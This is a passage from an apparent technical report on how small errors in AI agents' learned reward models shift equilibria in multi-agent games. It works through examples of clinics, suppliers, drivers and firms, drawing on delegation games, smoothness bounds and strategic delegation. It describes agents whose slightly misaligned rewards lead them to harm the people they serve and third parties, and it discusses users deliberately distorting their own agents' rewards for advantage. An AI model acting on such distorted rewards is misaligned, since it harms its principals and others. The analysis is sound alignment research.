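Now suppose the two suppliers are equally good, so that α is exactly 1, but the clinics have separate reward models. North's agent estimates α at 0.99 and South's at 1.01. Each agent computes the equilibria using its own estimate and picks the one with the highest payoffs. Because of these errors of 0.01, North chooses A, South chooses B, and both get 0 instead of 1.

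If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the two are independent, this happens half the time. More accurate reward models don't help at α = 1, because errors of 0.0001 have opposite signs just as often as errors of 0.01. Greater accuracy only narrows the range of α in which the agents can disagree. α is close to 1 for any two interchangeable options, such as two suppliers that sell the same goods at the same price.

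The agents could agree to choose A unless B looks better by at least 0.05. This solves the problem for equally good suppliers but moves the threshold to 1.05, where the agents can disagree in the same way.

The 2ε guarantee doesn't cover agents that choose different equilibria. If the agents train together, a mismatch is unlikely to last, because each would do better by matching the other. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when agents plan or train separately and then interact.

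### Equilibria that survive every small error

An error-proof equilibrium is a strategy combination that stays an equilibrium under every payoff error up to ε. Procaccia and Rosenschein, who call it an ε-robust equilibrium, show that it can't involve random choice. An agent is willing to randomize only between tied actions, and raising the score of one of them by ε breaks the tie. They also show that an equilibrium without random choice is error-proof exactly when its margin is at least 2ε. The worst error lowers the score of an agent's equilibrium action by ε and raises the score of its best alternative by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε.

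This gives a formula for a game's robustness level, the largest error that at least one of its equilibria is certain to survive:

ε* = max over a of { min over i and aᵢ′ ≠ aᵢ of [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] / 2 }.

Here a is a combination of actions, aᵢ′ is an alternative action for agent i, and a₋ᵢ is what the others do. Each cell of the table has a value equal to half the smallest amount that any agent would lose by deviating from it. The robustness level is the largest of these values. In the bulk-order game, pooling gives 0.5 and buying alone gives 1, so the level is 1.

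For the supplier and the buyer, the formula gives −0.05. The negative sign means that the game has no equilibrium without random choice. The magnitude, 0.05, is the smallest error that can create one, and it matches the error at which the supplier's mix reached 0.

The test also works in reverse, so a combination with a margin of at least 2ε in the *learned* game must be an equilibrium of the true one. Pooling just passes, because its learned margin of 0.6 is exactly twice the uniform error of 0.3.

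Errors just above the robustness level can cause a very large loss. In Procaccia and Rosenschein's example where errors of at most 2 move the only equilibrium from payoffs of 10 each to −10 each, the level is 0.5. Errors below 0.5 change nothing, but errors of 0.51 are enough to cause the whole drop.

Procaccia and Rosenschein say that error-proof equilibria rarely exist, so they also propose a weaker requirement, that some equilibrium of the true game and some equilibrium of the learned game give each agent payoffs that differ by at most ε. Such a pair always exists if each game has an equilibrium in which every agent gets its highest possible payoff. In general, though, deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for large games.

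An equilibrium that survives reward errors is of limited use if the agents don't choose it. When the suppliers are equally good, both clinics choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria with a margin of 1, and they survive any error up to 0.5. But an error of 0.01 was enough to make the clinics choose different suppliers.

### Are fragile games rare?

Many equilibria that fail the error-proof test still have a counterpart in every nearby game. An equilibrium is *essential* if every game with close enough payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. Neumann (2020), in *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games*, credits this idea to a 1962 paper by Wu Wen-Tsün and Jiang Jia-He. The mixed equilibrium between the supplier and the buyer is essential, but the equilibrium in which both clinics stay out of the records system is not. A game's only equilibrium must be essential, because nearby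 games also have equilibria and, by upper hemicontinuity, these have to be close to an equilibrium of the true game.

John Harsanyi's *regular* equilibria meet a stricter condition, which also makes them move smoothly as payoffs change. An equilibrium solves a set of equations, and it is regular if those equations aren't flat at the solution. For the buyer, the payoff from trusting minus the payoff from inspecting is 0.2p − 0.1, which has a slope of 0.2. An error of 0.04 in this difference moves the equilibrium value of p by 0.04/0.2 = 0.2.

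Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost all finite games have only regular equilibria. Drawing the payoffs at random from a continuous range would produce an exception with probability zero. For mean field games, which model very large populations of players, Neumann proves that an arbitrarily small change can turn any game into one with only essential equilibria. These results could suggest that the records system is an unusual case and that real games are well behaved.

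But a well-behaved game can still be very close to one that isn't. A random number between −1 and 1 is almost never exactly 0, yet it is within 0.1 of 0 a tenth of the time. With ε = 0.05, an error can reverse any payoff difference smaller than 0.1. Suppose the loss from each possible deviation at an equilibrium is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With two agents and one alternative action each, the equilibrium is error-proof 81% of the time. With ten agents and five alternatives each, all 50 losses have to be at least 0.1, which has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The actual error might still leave the equilibrium in place, but there is almost always some error within the bound that would remove it.

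Harsanyi's result also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. The clinics fail to coordinate when choosing between two equally good suppliers, even though that game is regular.

### Ties in games with sequential moves

Games in which agents move one after another also have ties that no change in the value of the outcomes can break. Suppose North's clinic could open a branch in South's town. If North stays out, North gets 4 and South gets 5. If North enters, South can either share the market, which gives each of them 3, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. North does better by staying out whatever South plans, so South never has to act on its plan. Sharing and fighting are therefore equally good plans for South, and any mixture of them is part of an equilibrium.

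A reward model that scores outcomes gives both plans the same score, so the tie remains. But analysts who build an empirical game from simulations may estimate each combination of plans separately. They might get 5.01 for South when it plans to share and 4.99 when it plans to fight, or the reverse. North stays out either way, so the difference does no harm.

It does matter if staying out is worth only 2 to North. In one equilibrium, North enters and South shares. In another, North stays out because South plans to fight. van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, discusses a similar example by Reinhard Selten and points out that the threat is not credible, since the second player would abandon it if it had to move. The equilibrium in which North stays out vanishes if the estimates slightly favor the plan to share and becomes strict if they slightly favor the plan to fight, so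 simulation noise determines whether an analyst finds it.

Because of such ties, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, proposed judging sets of equilibria instead of single ones. In the version of the game where staying out is worth 4, no single plan of South's survives every error, but the set of all equilibria in which North stays out does. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, note that almost all games with sequential moves have only finitely many equilibrium *outcomes*, even when they have infinitely many equilibria.

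Kohlberg and Mertens call a set of equilibria stable if there is always an equilibrium near it when agents occasionally slip and take an unintended action, and no smaller set within it has this property. Reward model errors are a harder test because, as Govindan and Wilson explain, slips correspond to only a small class of payoff errors. If North sometimes enters by accident, South is always better off planning to share, so the plan to share is stable by itself, but a payoff error can favor either plan. Govindan and Wilson also study what they call essential sets, which survive all small payoff errors. This seems the better standard for learned rewards, but they prefer stability because essential sets may include strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They call checking for stability in practice "a forbidding task".

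### Looking for approximate equilibria instead

Approximate equilibria are usually easier to work with than exact ones. Feinstein proves that, in the limit, the approximate equilibria of the learned games recover every equilibrium of the true game and nothing else. For this to hold, the learned game must first approach the true one while the tolerance stays fixed, and only then can the tolerance shrink to 0. The result also covers games with infinitely many strategies if payoffs vary smoothly enough.

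In his example with the two numbers, an estimate of 0.99 for x removed the equilibrium in which both players choose 0.5. Player 1's best response to 0.5 is now 0.495, but choosing 0.5 loses it only 0.000025. With any tolerance above that, both players choosing 0.5 still counts as an approximate equilibrium. Likewise, in the records system, both clinics staying out still counts with a tolerance of 0.002 if the error is at most 0.001.

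## Mistakes that cost one agent little and the others much

When several agents interact, the people they serve can lose more than any fixed multiple of the error. If the other agents' behavior is held fixed, an agent still loses at most 2ε from its own mistake. But the other agents can lose far more from that mistake, and they may be making it too.

### Two clinics that stop screening

Suppose the two clinics often transfer patients to each other. Before each transfer, the sending clinic's agent can screen the patient for infections or skip the test. Screening is slightly better for the sending clinic and much better for the receiving clinic. The true payoffs below come from Procaccia and Rosenschein's example, in which each agent's payoff falls from 10 to −10. The learned payoffs, in parentheses, are off by 0.51.

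| | South: Screen | South: Skip |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Screen** | 10, 10 (9.49, 9.49) | −9, 9 (−9.51, 9.51) |
| **North: Skip** | 9, −9 (9.51, −9.51) | −10, −10 (−9.49, −9.49) |

Each clinic gets 10, minus 1 if its own agent skips the screening test and minus 19 if the other clinic's agent does. In the true game, screening is better for a clinic by 1 whatever the other clinic does. Each reward model scores screening 0.51 too low and skipping 0.51 too high, which turns this advantage into a disadvantage of 0.02. Both agents therefore skip the test, and both clinics get −10.

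Each clinic loses 20, but only 1 of that comes from its own agent's mistake. The remaining 19 comes from the other clinic's agent, which ignores this harm because it belongs to the nonstrategic part of the payoffs.

If only North's reward model is wrong, North gets 9 instead of 10. South gets −9, a loss of 19 for its clinic, even though its own reward model is perfect.

The errors have turned a harmless game into a prisoner's dilemma. Under the learned payoffs, each agent does better by skipping the test, but each would score 9.49 if neither skipped it and −9.49 if both did. Errors can also improve the outcome. If skipping the test really saved a clinic 1, both agents would skip it and each clinic would get −8. Errors of 0.51 could then make both agents run the test, and each clinic would get 10.

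### Why no multiple of ε is enough

The example extends to any number of agents. Suppose each of n agents can make a good or a bad choice. A bad choice costs the agent that makes it δ and costs every other agent M. All the agents making the good choice is then an equilibrium with margin δ, and any uniform error above δ/2 can make all of them choose badly. Each agent then loses

δ + (n − 1)M.

For errors just above δ/2, this loss is about 2 + 2(n − 1)M/δ times the error. The ratio is 40 for the two clinics. If ten clinics exchange patients in the same way, each loses 172 from errors of 0.51.

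The same thing happens when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the effect does not depend on the large payoffs behind the figure of 172. With two agents, δ = 0.001 and M = 0.999, an error just above 0.0005 lowers both agents' payoffs from 1 to 0. For any error size, however small, a small enough δ gives a game in which an error of that size lowers every agent's payoff from 1 to 0.

In each of these games, the loss disappears once the error falls below δ/2. But δ differs from game to game, so no single accuracy target is safe for all of them.

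A single agent can also cause a catastrophe, but only if it makes a large error about some outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings. It values the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 1 instead of 0. That error is as large as the entire scale, while the clinics' errors are about 2.6% of theirs.

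### When people delegate to agents

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyzes this kind of failure more generally. In a delegation game, each person has an agent that acts for them, and the agents' payoffs may differ from the people's. In this report's terms, the people's payoffs form the true game and the agents' payoffs form the learned game.

In one example, two self-driving vehicles each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. Both vehicles' payoffs favor the motorway, so both take it, and the first vehicle's passenger gets a payoff of 2 while the second's gets 3. The first passenger would have preferred the beachfront road. If the first vehicle had taken it, the passengers would have got 4 and 6. Its misaligned choice lowers its own passenger's payoff by 2 and the other passenger's by 3.

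Sourbut and colleagues describe such games with four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment (IA) compares a person's payoffs with their agent's, after shifting and rescaling both, because different scales can express the same preferences. It is 1 minus half the distance between the results, which makes it 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- Individual capability (IC) is 1 − q if an agent misses a share q of what it could gain. The share is relative to the difference between its best and worst available payoffs, given what the others do.
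- Collective alignment (CA) measures how close the agents' payoffs are to those of the group as a whole. It is 1 if all agents have the same preferences.
- Collective capability (CC) measures how well the agents cooperate. For agents that respond perfectly, it is 0 if they may do as badly as in their worst equilibrium and 1 if they reach the combination with the highest total learned payoff.

By the version of the alignment measure used in the experiments, each clinic's agent has an individual alignment of 0.97, which looks close to perfect, yet the clinics go from the best possible welfare to the worst.

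To see why, let s* be the truly best combination of actions and s the one the agents play. Replacing true payoffs with learned ones adds an error of at most ε at each combination, so

uᵢ(s*) − uᵢ(s) ≤ [ûᵢ(s*) − ûᵢ(s)] + 2ε.

An agent acting alone chose s over s*, so the difference in square brackets is never positive and the agent loses at most 2ε. In a game, an agent can't choose s* by itself, so the difference may be large. For each clinic it is 9.49 − (−9.49) = 18.98. Adding 2ε = 1.02 gives 20, which is exactly what each clinic loses.

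Sourbut and colleagues average this inequality over all agents and express the error through individual alignment:

w(s*) − w(s) ≤ (1/n) Σ rᵢ[ûᵢ(s*) − ûᵢ(s)] + (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ).

Here w is the average true payoff, mᵢ measures how widely person i's payoffs vary, and rᵢ is mᵢ divided by the same measure for the agent. The constant K converts the distance between two sets of payoffs into the largest gap between them. The last term grows only in proportion to the misalignment, so any disproportionate harm must come from the first term.

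Their main theorem divides that first term into three parts. In the table, ŵ* is the highest average learned payoff of any combination, ŵ₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium, and ŵ_q is the average in the worst outcome that the agents' individual capabilities allow. The factor r lies between the smallest and largest rᵢ.

| Source of loss | Term in the bound | Value for the clinics |
|---|---|---|
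| Misaligned rewards | (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | 2.0 |
| Imperfect responses | r(ŵ₀ − ŵ_q) | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | r(1 − CC)(ŵ* − ŵ₀) | 19.0 |
| Mismatched scales | R | 0 |

The total is about 21, slightly more than the actual loss of 20. Nearly all of it comes from the failure to cooperate, though agents with correct rewards would have no reason to fail. In this bound, a small reward error can do great harm by changing the game the agents play, while the misalignment term stays small.

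The remainder R matters when the agents' rewards are on different scales. Suppose all the agents share their people's preferences exactly and cooperate perfectly, but South's agent measures its rewards in units that make them ten times as large. The agents maximize the sum of their own payoffs, so their compromises favor South. R is zero if all the scales match, and can be made zero if the agents have identical preferences.

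### Nearly shared interests and nearly perfect agents

Agents with nearly identical preferences can still suffer large losses. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number. Both receive the lower number, plus a small bonus for whoever named it and minus a small penalty for the other. Each player wants to name slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the minimum. As the number of choices grows and the bonus shrinks relative to the payoffs, collective alignment approaches 1, yet the players lose almost everything.

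Reward errors can create this dilemma even when people's interests coincide completely. Suppose two clinics, North and South, each set a hygiene standard from 1 to 100, and they share so many patients that both get a payoff equal to the lower standard. Both would like to choose 100. Now suppose each reward model adds 1.1 when its clinic has the lower standard and subtracts 1.1 when it has the higher one. If South chooses 100, North's agent scores 100 for matching it and 100.1 for choosing 99. The same reasoning applies at every level above 1, so the only equilibrium of the learned game is for both to choose 1, and an error of 1.1 has reduced each clinic's true payoff by 99.

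Small mistakes in choosing actions can be as harmful as mistakes in the rewards. Suppose each agent may miss a share q of what it could gain. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any q above zero, however small, there is a game in which welfare can then fall arbitrarily close to the worst possible, even though every exact equilibrium gives all the agents their highest possible payoff.

A game with three actions shows how this can happen. If both agents choose A, each gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 0.00099. If only one agent then switches, it gets 0.001 by choosing A or 0 by choosing C. When both choose B, each therefore gets only 1% less than it could by switching alone, although both would get about a thousand times more if they both chose A. The difference is only 1% because an agent can get at most 0.001 while the other chooses B.

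This danger differs from the one in the screening example. If A is also the best response to A by a wide margin, a small reward error can turn the bad outcome into a second equilibrium but can't remove the good one. The harm then depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Random games change more gradually

Sourbut and colleagues also tested their measures on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each and calculated the people's average welfare over the outcomes that the agents' capabilities allowed. Welfare rose gradually with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. The same pattern appeared in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical bounds were looser there.

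These results are compatible with the worst cases, partly because an average over many games hides sudden losses in individual ones. Suppose the advantage of screening is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across pairs of clinics, while the harm to the other clinic is always 19. Worst-case errors of 0.5 then overturn the equilibrium in a tenth of the pairs, and each clinic in those pairs loses between 19 and 20. The average loss per clinic over all pairs is about 2 and rises steadily as the error grows, even though each clinic loses either nothing or at least 19.

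Errors also have to point in the harmful direction. Suppose a reward model's errors on screening and skipping are independent and equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε, regardless of what the other clinic does. In the original example, errors of up to 0.51 then make an agent skip the test only about once in 5,000 draws. With errors of up to 1, an agent skips the test 12.5% of the time, and each clinic loses 2.5 on average. That average is more than the 2 an agent acting alone could lose in the worst case.

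Random games may also be too lenient a test. When payoffs are drawn at random, an agent's choice usually affects the others about as much as it affects the agent itself. But in infection control or pollution, most of the harm falls on others, so an average over random games is a poor guide to deployments in such settings.

### A bound for smooth games

The damage is limited in games where a good choice still pays off when others choose badly. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, makes this idea precise. Let W(s) be the total payoff at s, and let W* be the total at the best combination s*. Starting from s, let each agent in turn switch alone to its action in s*, and add up the payoffs that the switching agents get. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s,

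Σ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW* − μW(s).

Roughgarden uses this condition to bound the price of anarchy, which compares the welfare of the worst equilibrium with the best possible welfare. The argument also works when agents have slightly wrong rewards. If s is an equilibrium of the learned game, then in the true game:

W(s) ≥ Σ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − 2nε, because no agent can gain more than 2ε by switching alone;

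Σ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW* − μW(s), because the game is smooth.

Put together,

W(s) ≥ (λW* − 2nε)/(1 + μ), provided μ is above −1.

In one of Roughgarden's examples, companies compete by choosing where to build facilities. Here λ = μ = 1, so total welfare is at least W*/2 − nε. With n = 10 companies, W* = 10 and an error of ε = 0.01, the guarantee falls from 5 to 4.9, a reduction of only ε per company.

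The error can still reduce welfare by more than 0.1. If the companies would have reached the best outcome with correct rewards, an error might move them to an equilibrium worth about half as much. The bound limits how bad the result can be, but the loss is guaranteed to be proportional to ε only when λ/(1 + μ) = 1.

The screening example meets even that condition, and the bound shows where its large loss comes from. Add 10 to every payoff so that the lowest is 0 and W* is 40. The game is then smooth with λ = 0.05 and μ = −0.95, and the bound becomes

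W(s) ≥ (2 − 4ε)/0.05 = 40 − 80ε.

The clinics together can lose up to 80ε, or 40ε each, instead of 2ε each. At ε = 0.5, the bound allows them to lose everything, and this is exactly where the equilibrium can change. The extra factor of 20 is the total harm from skipping the test (20) divided by the harm to the clinic that skips it (1).

Developers can reduce this factor by making each agent count the harm it does to others. If both clinics' agents maximize the sum of the two learned rewards, screening has an advantage of 20 instead of 1. The errors in the two rewards can add up, so each reward would have to be off by more than 5, rather than 0.5, before the agents stopped screening.

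The smoothness bound also applies to agents that keep learning and never settle on an equilibrium. Many learning methods guarantee that an agent's average reward will eventually be almost as high as any fixed action would have earned. If an agent meets this guarantee under the learned rewards, then no fixed action would have earned it much more than 2ε extra per round under the true rewards. Average welfare therefore meets the same bound, up to a term that vanishes with time.

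### Drivers with the wrong travel times

In traffic, drivers can partly escape the harm that others cause. *Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2014) studies road networks with so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects traffic. The drivers choose routes using wrong cost estimates, and the paper compares their true total cost with the lowest possible total.

Suppose the travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic. With correct estimates, total travel time is at most 4/3 of the minimum. If all drivers use the same estimates, wrong by a factor of at most 1.1 in either direction, the bound rises to 4/3 × 1.1², or about 1.61. When drivers' estimates differ from one another, Meir and Parkes get a bound of about 2.93 for errors of the same size. Part of that increase comes from the method of proof, which gives a bound of 2 instead of 4/3 even without errors.

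Large errors can be much worse. In one example, drivers choose between a road that always takes 1 hour and a road whose travel time depends on traffic. Suppose the second road truly takes 0.02 hours when everyone uses it, but the drivers believe it takes 2 hours. Half of them then take each road, and the average trip lasts about half an hour, 25 times as long as necessary. Both the true game and the learned game are smooth, so checking each one separately isn't enough. The bound also has to account for the difference between them.

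On some road networks, drivers with correct estimates are protected from other drivers' mistakes, however large. A network is series-parallel if it can be built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If all drivers make the same trip on such a network, a driver with correct estimates never takes longer than it would if everyone's estimates were correct. On other networks, the driver takes no longer than it would if there were k times as many drivers, all with correct estimates, where k depends on the network's shape. For two routes connected by a shortcut, k is 2. The clinics have no such protection because they can't avoid the patients they receive, whereas a driver can leave a crowded road.

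Wrong estimates can even shorten trips. In another example, drivers with correct estimates all crowd onto a route through a shortcut, and the average travel time is 2. If they plan as though traffic were three times as heavy, they avoid the shortcut and the average falls to 1.25, close to the minimum of 1.23. Tolls are a deliberate use of the same effect. If each driver pays for the delay they cause others, drivers who minimize their own travel time plus tolls also minimize everyone's total travel time.

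### Games whose equilibria stay close

Another way to limit the damage is to require that every approximate equilibrium be close to an exact one. In *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues study two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. They call a game (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if every ε-equilibrium is within distance Δ of the same exact equilibrium. The distance is the larger of the two players' changes in strategy, measured in total variation.

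If the reward error is at most ε, agents at a learned equilibrium play a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game. If the true game is also (2ε, Δ)-stable, each player's strategy is within Δ of the true equilibrium. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each player's change in strategy can alter any payoff by at most Δ, so every player's payoff is within 2Δ of its value at that equilibrium.

Some familiar games are very stable. Awasthi and colleagues show that in rock-paper-scissors, Δ is four times the tolerance if the tolerance is at most 1/6. With a reward error of 0.01, the tolerance is 0.02, so each player's strategy moves by at most 0.08. The guarantee is stronger in a game where each player has one action that is always better by 1, since Δ then equals the tolerance.

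The screening game is less stable. When its payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the advantage of screening is only 0.05. An agent that skips the test with probability p could gain 0.05p by always screening, so a tolerance of 2ε allows p to be as high as 40ε. With a rescaled error of 0.01, the agents could skip the test up to 40% of the time. The game's Δ is 20 times the tolerance, the same factor as in the smoothness bound.

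Balcan and Braverman (2017), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, state a similar condition directly in terms of payoffs. They require that small changes in the payoffs don't drastically change the equilibria. They use this condition to compute approximate equilibria faster, but it is also close to what developers would want from a game whose payoffs are learned rewards.

The strict definition of stability excludes games with several equilibria that are far apart, such as the clinics' bulk-order game. Awasthi and colleagues therefore define a weaker version that allows several equilibria, provided that moving a distance Δ away from any of them gives some player an incentive of at least ε to deviate. This condition can isolate each equilibrium from the others, but it doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

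## How agents' responses to each other multiply an error

When agents choose among a few fixed actions, a small error either doesn't change their choices or changes the outcome abruptly. Many agents instead choose a quantity, such as a price or an amount to produce, and then almost any error shifts the outcome a little. The shift barely reduces the payoff of the agent that makes the mistake, but the other agents respond to it, and their responses can make both the shift and the losses many times larger.

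### First-order and second-order losses

Suppose a single company sells disinfectant, and its agent decides how much to produce. If total output is Q, the price is 24 − Q, and each unit costs 12 to make. An output of q then earns a profit of q(12 − q), which is highest at q = 6, where it is 36. Suppose the agent's reward model uses a unit cost of 11.4, which is 0.6 too low. The agent then produces 6.3 and the company earns 35.91, which is 0.09 less than the maximum.

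The loss is small because the profit curve is flat at its top. An error of e in the unit cost changes output by e/2 but lowers profit by only e²/4, so halving the error cuts the loss by three quarters. Economists call an effect proportional to e first-order and one proportional to e² second-order. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen pointed out in 1985 that mistakes with only a second-order cost to the people who make them can still have a first-order effect on a market's equilibrium.

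We can see this by adding a second company with the same costs. Each agent's best output is now half the difference between 12 and the other's output. With correct rewards, each produces 4 and earns 16. The last column below is the buyers' surplus, which is how much more they would have been willing to pay than they did.

| Cost understated by 0.6 for | Outputs | Profits | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
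| Neither company | 4, 4 | 16, 16 | 32 |
| Both companies | 4.2, 4.2 | 15.12, 15.12 | 35.28 |
| Company 1 only | 4.4, 3.8 | 16.72, 14.44 | 33.62 |

If both reward models are wrong, each company loses 0.88, almost ten times what the single company lost. For an error e, each company's loss is 4e/3 + 2e²/9, which is roughly proportional to e when e is small. Reducing the error from 0.6 to 0.06 lowers each company's loss to 0.081, while a single company's loss falls to 0.0009.

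The buyers gain 3.28 from the higher output, which is more than the companies lose together. An error that hurts the people the agents serve can therefore help everyone else. An error in the other direction helps the companies and hurts the buyers. If both reward models overstate the cost by 0.6, each company produces 3.8 and earns 16.72, and the buyers' surplus falls to 28.88.

The first-order part also depends on the two errors having something in common. If each error is equally likely to be +0.6 or −0.6, independently of the other, a company earns 15.96 on average, only 0.04 below the correct figure, though individual outcomes range from 13.60 to 18.40. Two reward models trained on the same data, or by the same method, will probably share some errors, and those don't average out.

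### Why someone may want a wrong reward

When only company 1's reward model is wrong, company 1 earns more than it would with a correct one, because company 2's agent responds to the extra output by cutting its own, which raises the price company 1 gets. If company 2 had kept producing 4, company 1 would have produced 4.3 and lost 0.09, as the single company did.

Economists knew this effect from the way companies pay managers. John Vickers (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), showed that owners can gain from strategic delegation, which means hiring someone to pursue a goal other than their own. A manager paid 75% for profit and 25% for revenue behaves as though the unit cost were 9 instead of 12. If company 1 hires such a manager and company 2 doesn't, company 1 produces 6 and earns 18, while company 2 produces 3 and earns 9. If both delegate and each chooses its best weights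 given the other's, they put 20% of the weight on revenue, and each earns 11.52 instead of the 16 it would earn if neither delegated.

People who use learning agents have the same incentive. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each report their costs or preferences to an agent, which then plays a game many times and learns from the results. Judged by what its user reported, each agent does nearly as well as any fixed action would have. One of their examples is equivalent to the disinfectant market, but in smaller units. A user who understates their cost to their agent earns 1/32 instead of 1/36 if the other user is honest. When both report strategically, each earns only 1/50.

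Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, in markets like this with two companies, strategic reporting never lowers total output or raises the price. If both companies stay in the market, neither ends up better off than under honest reporting. But a company with much lower costs can sometimes drive the other out and earn more. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if one company would produce nothing anyway, or if both have zero costs and so can't understate them.

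In one of the paper's other games, strategic reporting raises both users' payoffs. In a variant of matching pennies, a user can raise its payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by misreporting, but when both users report strategically, each gets the same payoff as when both report honestly.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits that player. A small distortion has a negligible direct effect on the player's true payoff, which is flat near the player's best action, but the resulting change in the other players' behavior usually has a first-order effect. A distortion in the wrong direction hurts the player. Company 1, for example, would earn only 15.12 if its reward model overstated its cost by 0.6.

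Heifetz and colleagues' main result assumes that players can see each other's distorted preferences, but the agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's model only need to see each other's actions. If company 2's agent assumed that company 1's reward was correct and never adjusted, however, company 1 would gain nothing from the distortion.

This weakens the usual incentive to fix a reward model, because correcting the error would lower company 1's profit by 0.72. If the company tried several agents and kept the one that earned the most, it might well keep one with a wrong reward. Heifetz and colleagues prove a version of this for populations. When more successful types spread at the expense of less successful ones, the population generally doesn't converge to maximizing true payoffs.

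### The multiplier

Suppose the agents of two clinics, North and South, each decide how many hours a week to spend on shared patient records. An hour is worth more if the other clinic also keeps its records up to date. If North spends x hours and South spends y, North's payoff is

x(1 + 0.9y) − x²/2,

and its best choice is x = 1 + 0.9y. South's payoff has the same form. In equilibrium, both spend 10 hours and get a payoff of 50.

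Now suppose both reward models put 0.9 in place of the 1. If South stayed at 10 hours, North would choose 9.9 and lose 0.005. But South also cuts its hours by 0.1, so North cuts another 0.09 in response, then another 0.081, and so on. The cuts add up to

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

Both clinics end up at 9 hours with a payoff of 41.4. Each loses 8.6, which is 1,720 times what North would have lost if South had not changed its hours.

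The same calculation works for any number of agents. Let the vector x list their actions, let b list what each would choose if all the others chose 0, and let Bᵢⱼ be the slope of agent i's response to agent j. In equilibrium, x = b + Bx. If errors shift the best responses directly by d, the equilibrium shifts by some Δ that includes the responses to the shift itself:

Δ = d + BΔ, so Δ = (I − B)⁻¹d,

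where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix is the multiplier. If every agent makes the same error and changes its action by β when all the others change theirs by 1, the multiplier is simply 1/(1 − β). It is 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. When responses are curved rather than straight, the formula holds approximately for small errors.

A large multiplier doesn't always mean a large effect, because it applies to the shift in the best response, not to the error in the reward. Suppose each agent's best action is 10% its own target plus 90% the other agent's action. With the other agent's action held fixed, an error of 1 in both targets moves each best response by only 0.1. The multiplier is 10, so the equilibrium moves by 1, as far as it would if each agent pursued only its own target.

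Errors in the slope are more dangerous. If the slope in the records game were 0.99, each clinic would spend 100 hours (ignoring the length of a week). If errors in their reward models lowered the slope to 0.98, each would spend 50.

### Complements and substitutes

Hours spent on records are strategic complements, meaning an agent spends more hours when the others do. The two companies' outputs are strategic substitutes, since each company produces less when the other produces more. Each company's best response has a slope of −1/2, so the multiplier for a shared error is 1/1.5, or 2/3. If both companies understate the cost by 0.6, each best response rises by 0.3, but each output rises by only 0.2.

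Substitutes amplify errors that point in opposite directions. For two agents, the multiplier for equal and opposite errors is 1/(1 + β), which is 2 for the companies. If company 1's reward model understates the cost by 0.6 and company 2's overstates it by 0.6, their outputs move to 4.6 and 3.4. If the slope β were −0.9, the multiplier would be 10. Substitutes are therefore not always safe, even though they suppress errors that the reward models share.

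An agent with an accurate reward model also responds differently in the two cases. When only company 1's reward model is wrong, company 1 raises its output by 0.4 and company 2 cuts its own by 0.2, which offsets half of the increase. In the records game, when only North's reward model is wrong, North's hours fall by 0.53 and South's fall by 0.47.

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran found a similar contrast in laboratory experiments with people. Participants set prices, then the experimenters announced a change that called for new prices. Prices reached the new equilibrium quickly when they were substitutes and slowly when they were complements. With complements, a participant who expects others to keep their old prices has a reason to do the same, so even participants who understand the change adjust slowly.

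### When correcting the error doesn't undo the damage

If the multiplier can grow as the agents' actions change, an equilibrium can disappear altogether. Suppose that keeping records is of little use until both clinics put in real effort. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. When the other clinic's effort is y, the best response is

s + 3y² − 2y³,

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. The true value of s is 0. The game then has three equilibria in which both clinics make the same effort: 0, 0.5 and 1. The payoff (effort times the best-response formula, minus half the effort squared) is 0.5 for each clinic at full effort and 0 at none.

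Suppose the agents start at full effort and both reward models underestimate s. If the estimate is −0.09, effort settles at 0.85 and the true payoff falls to 0.43. If the estimate is −0.10, effort falls to 0. As the estimate decreases, the equilibrium that starts at 1 moves down and the one that starts at 0.5 moves up, until they meet at 0.79 and vanish when the estimate reaches −0.096, a point called a fold. The multiplier for a small further error is 1 at full effort and about 4.5 at an effort of 0.85, and it grows without limit as the equilibrium approaches the fold.

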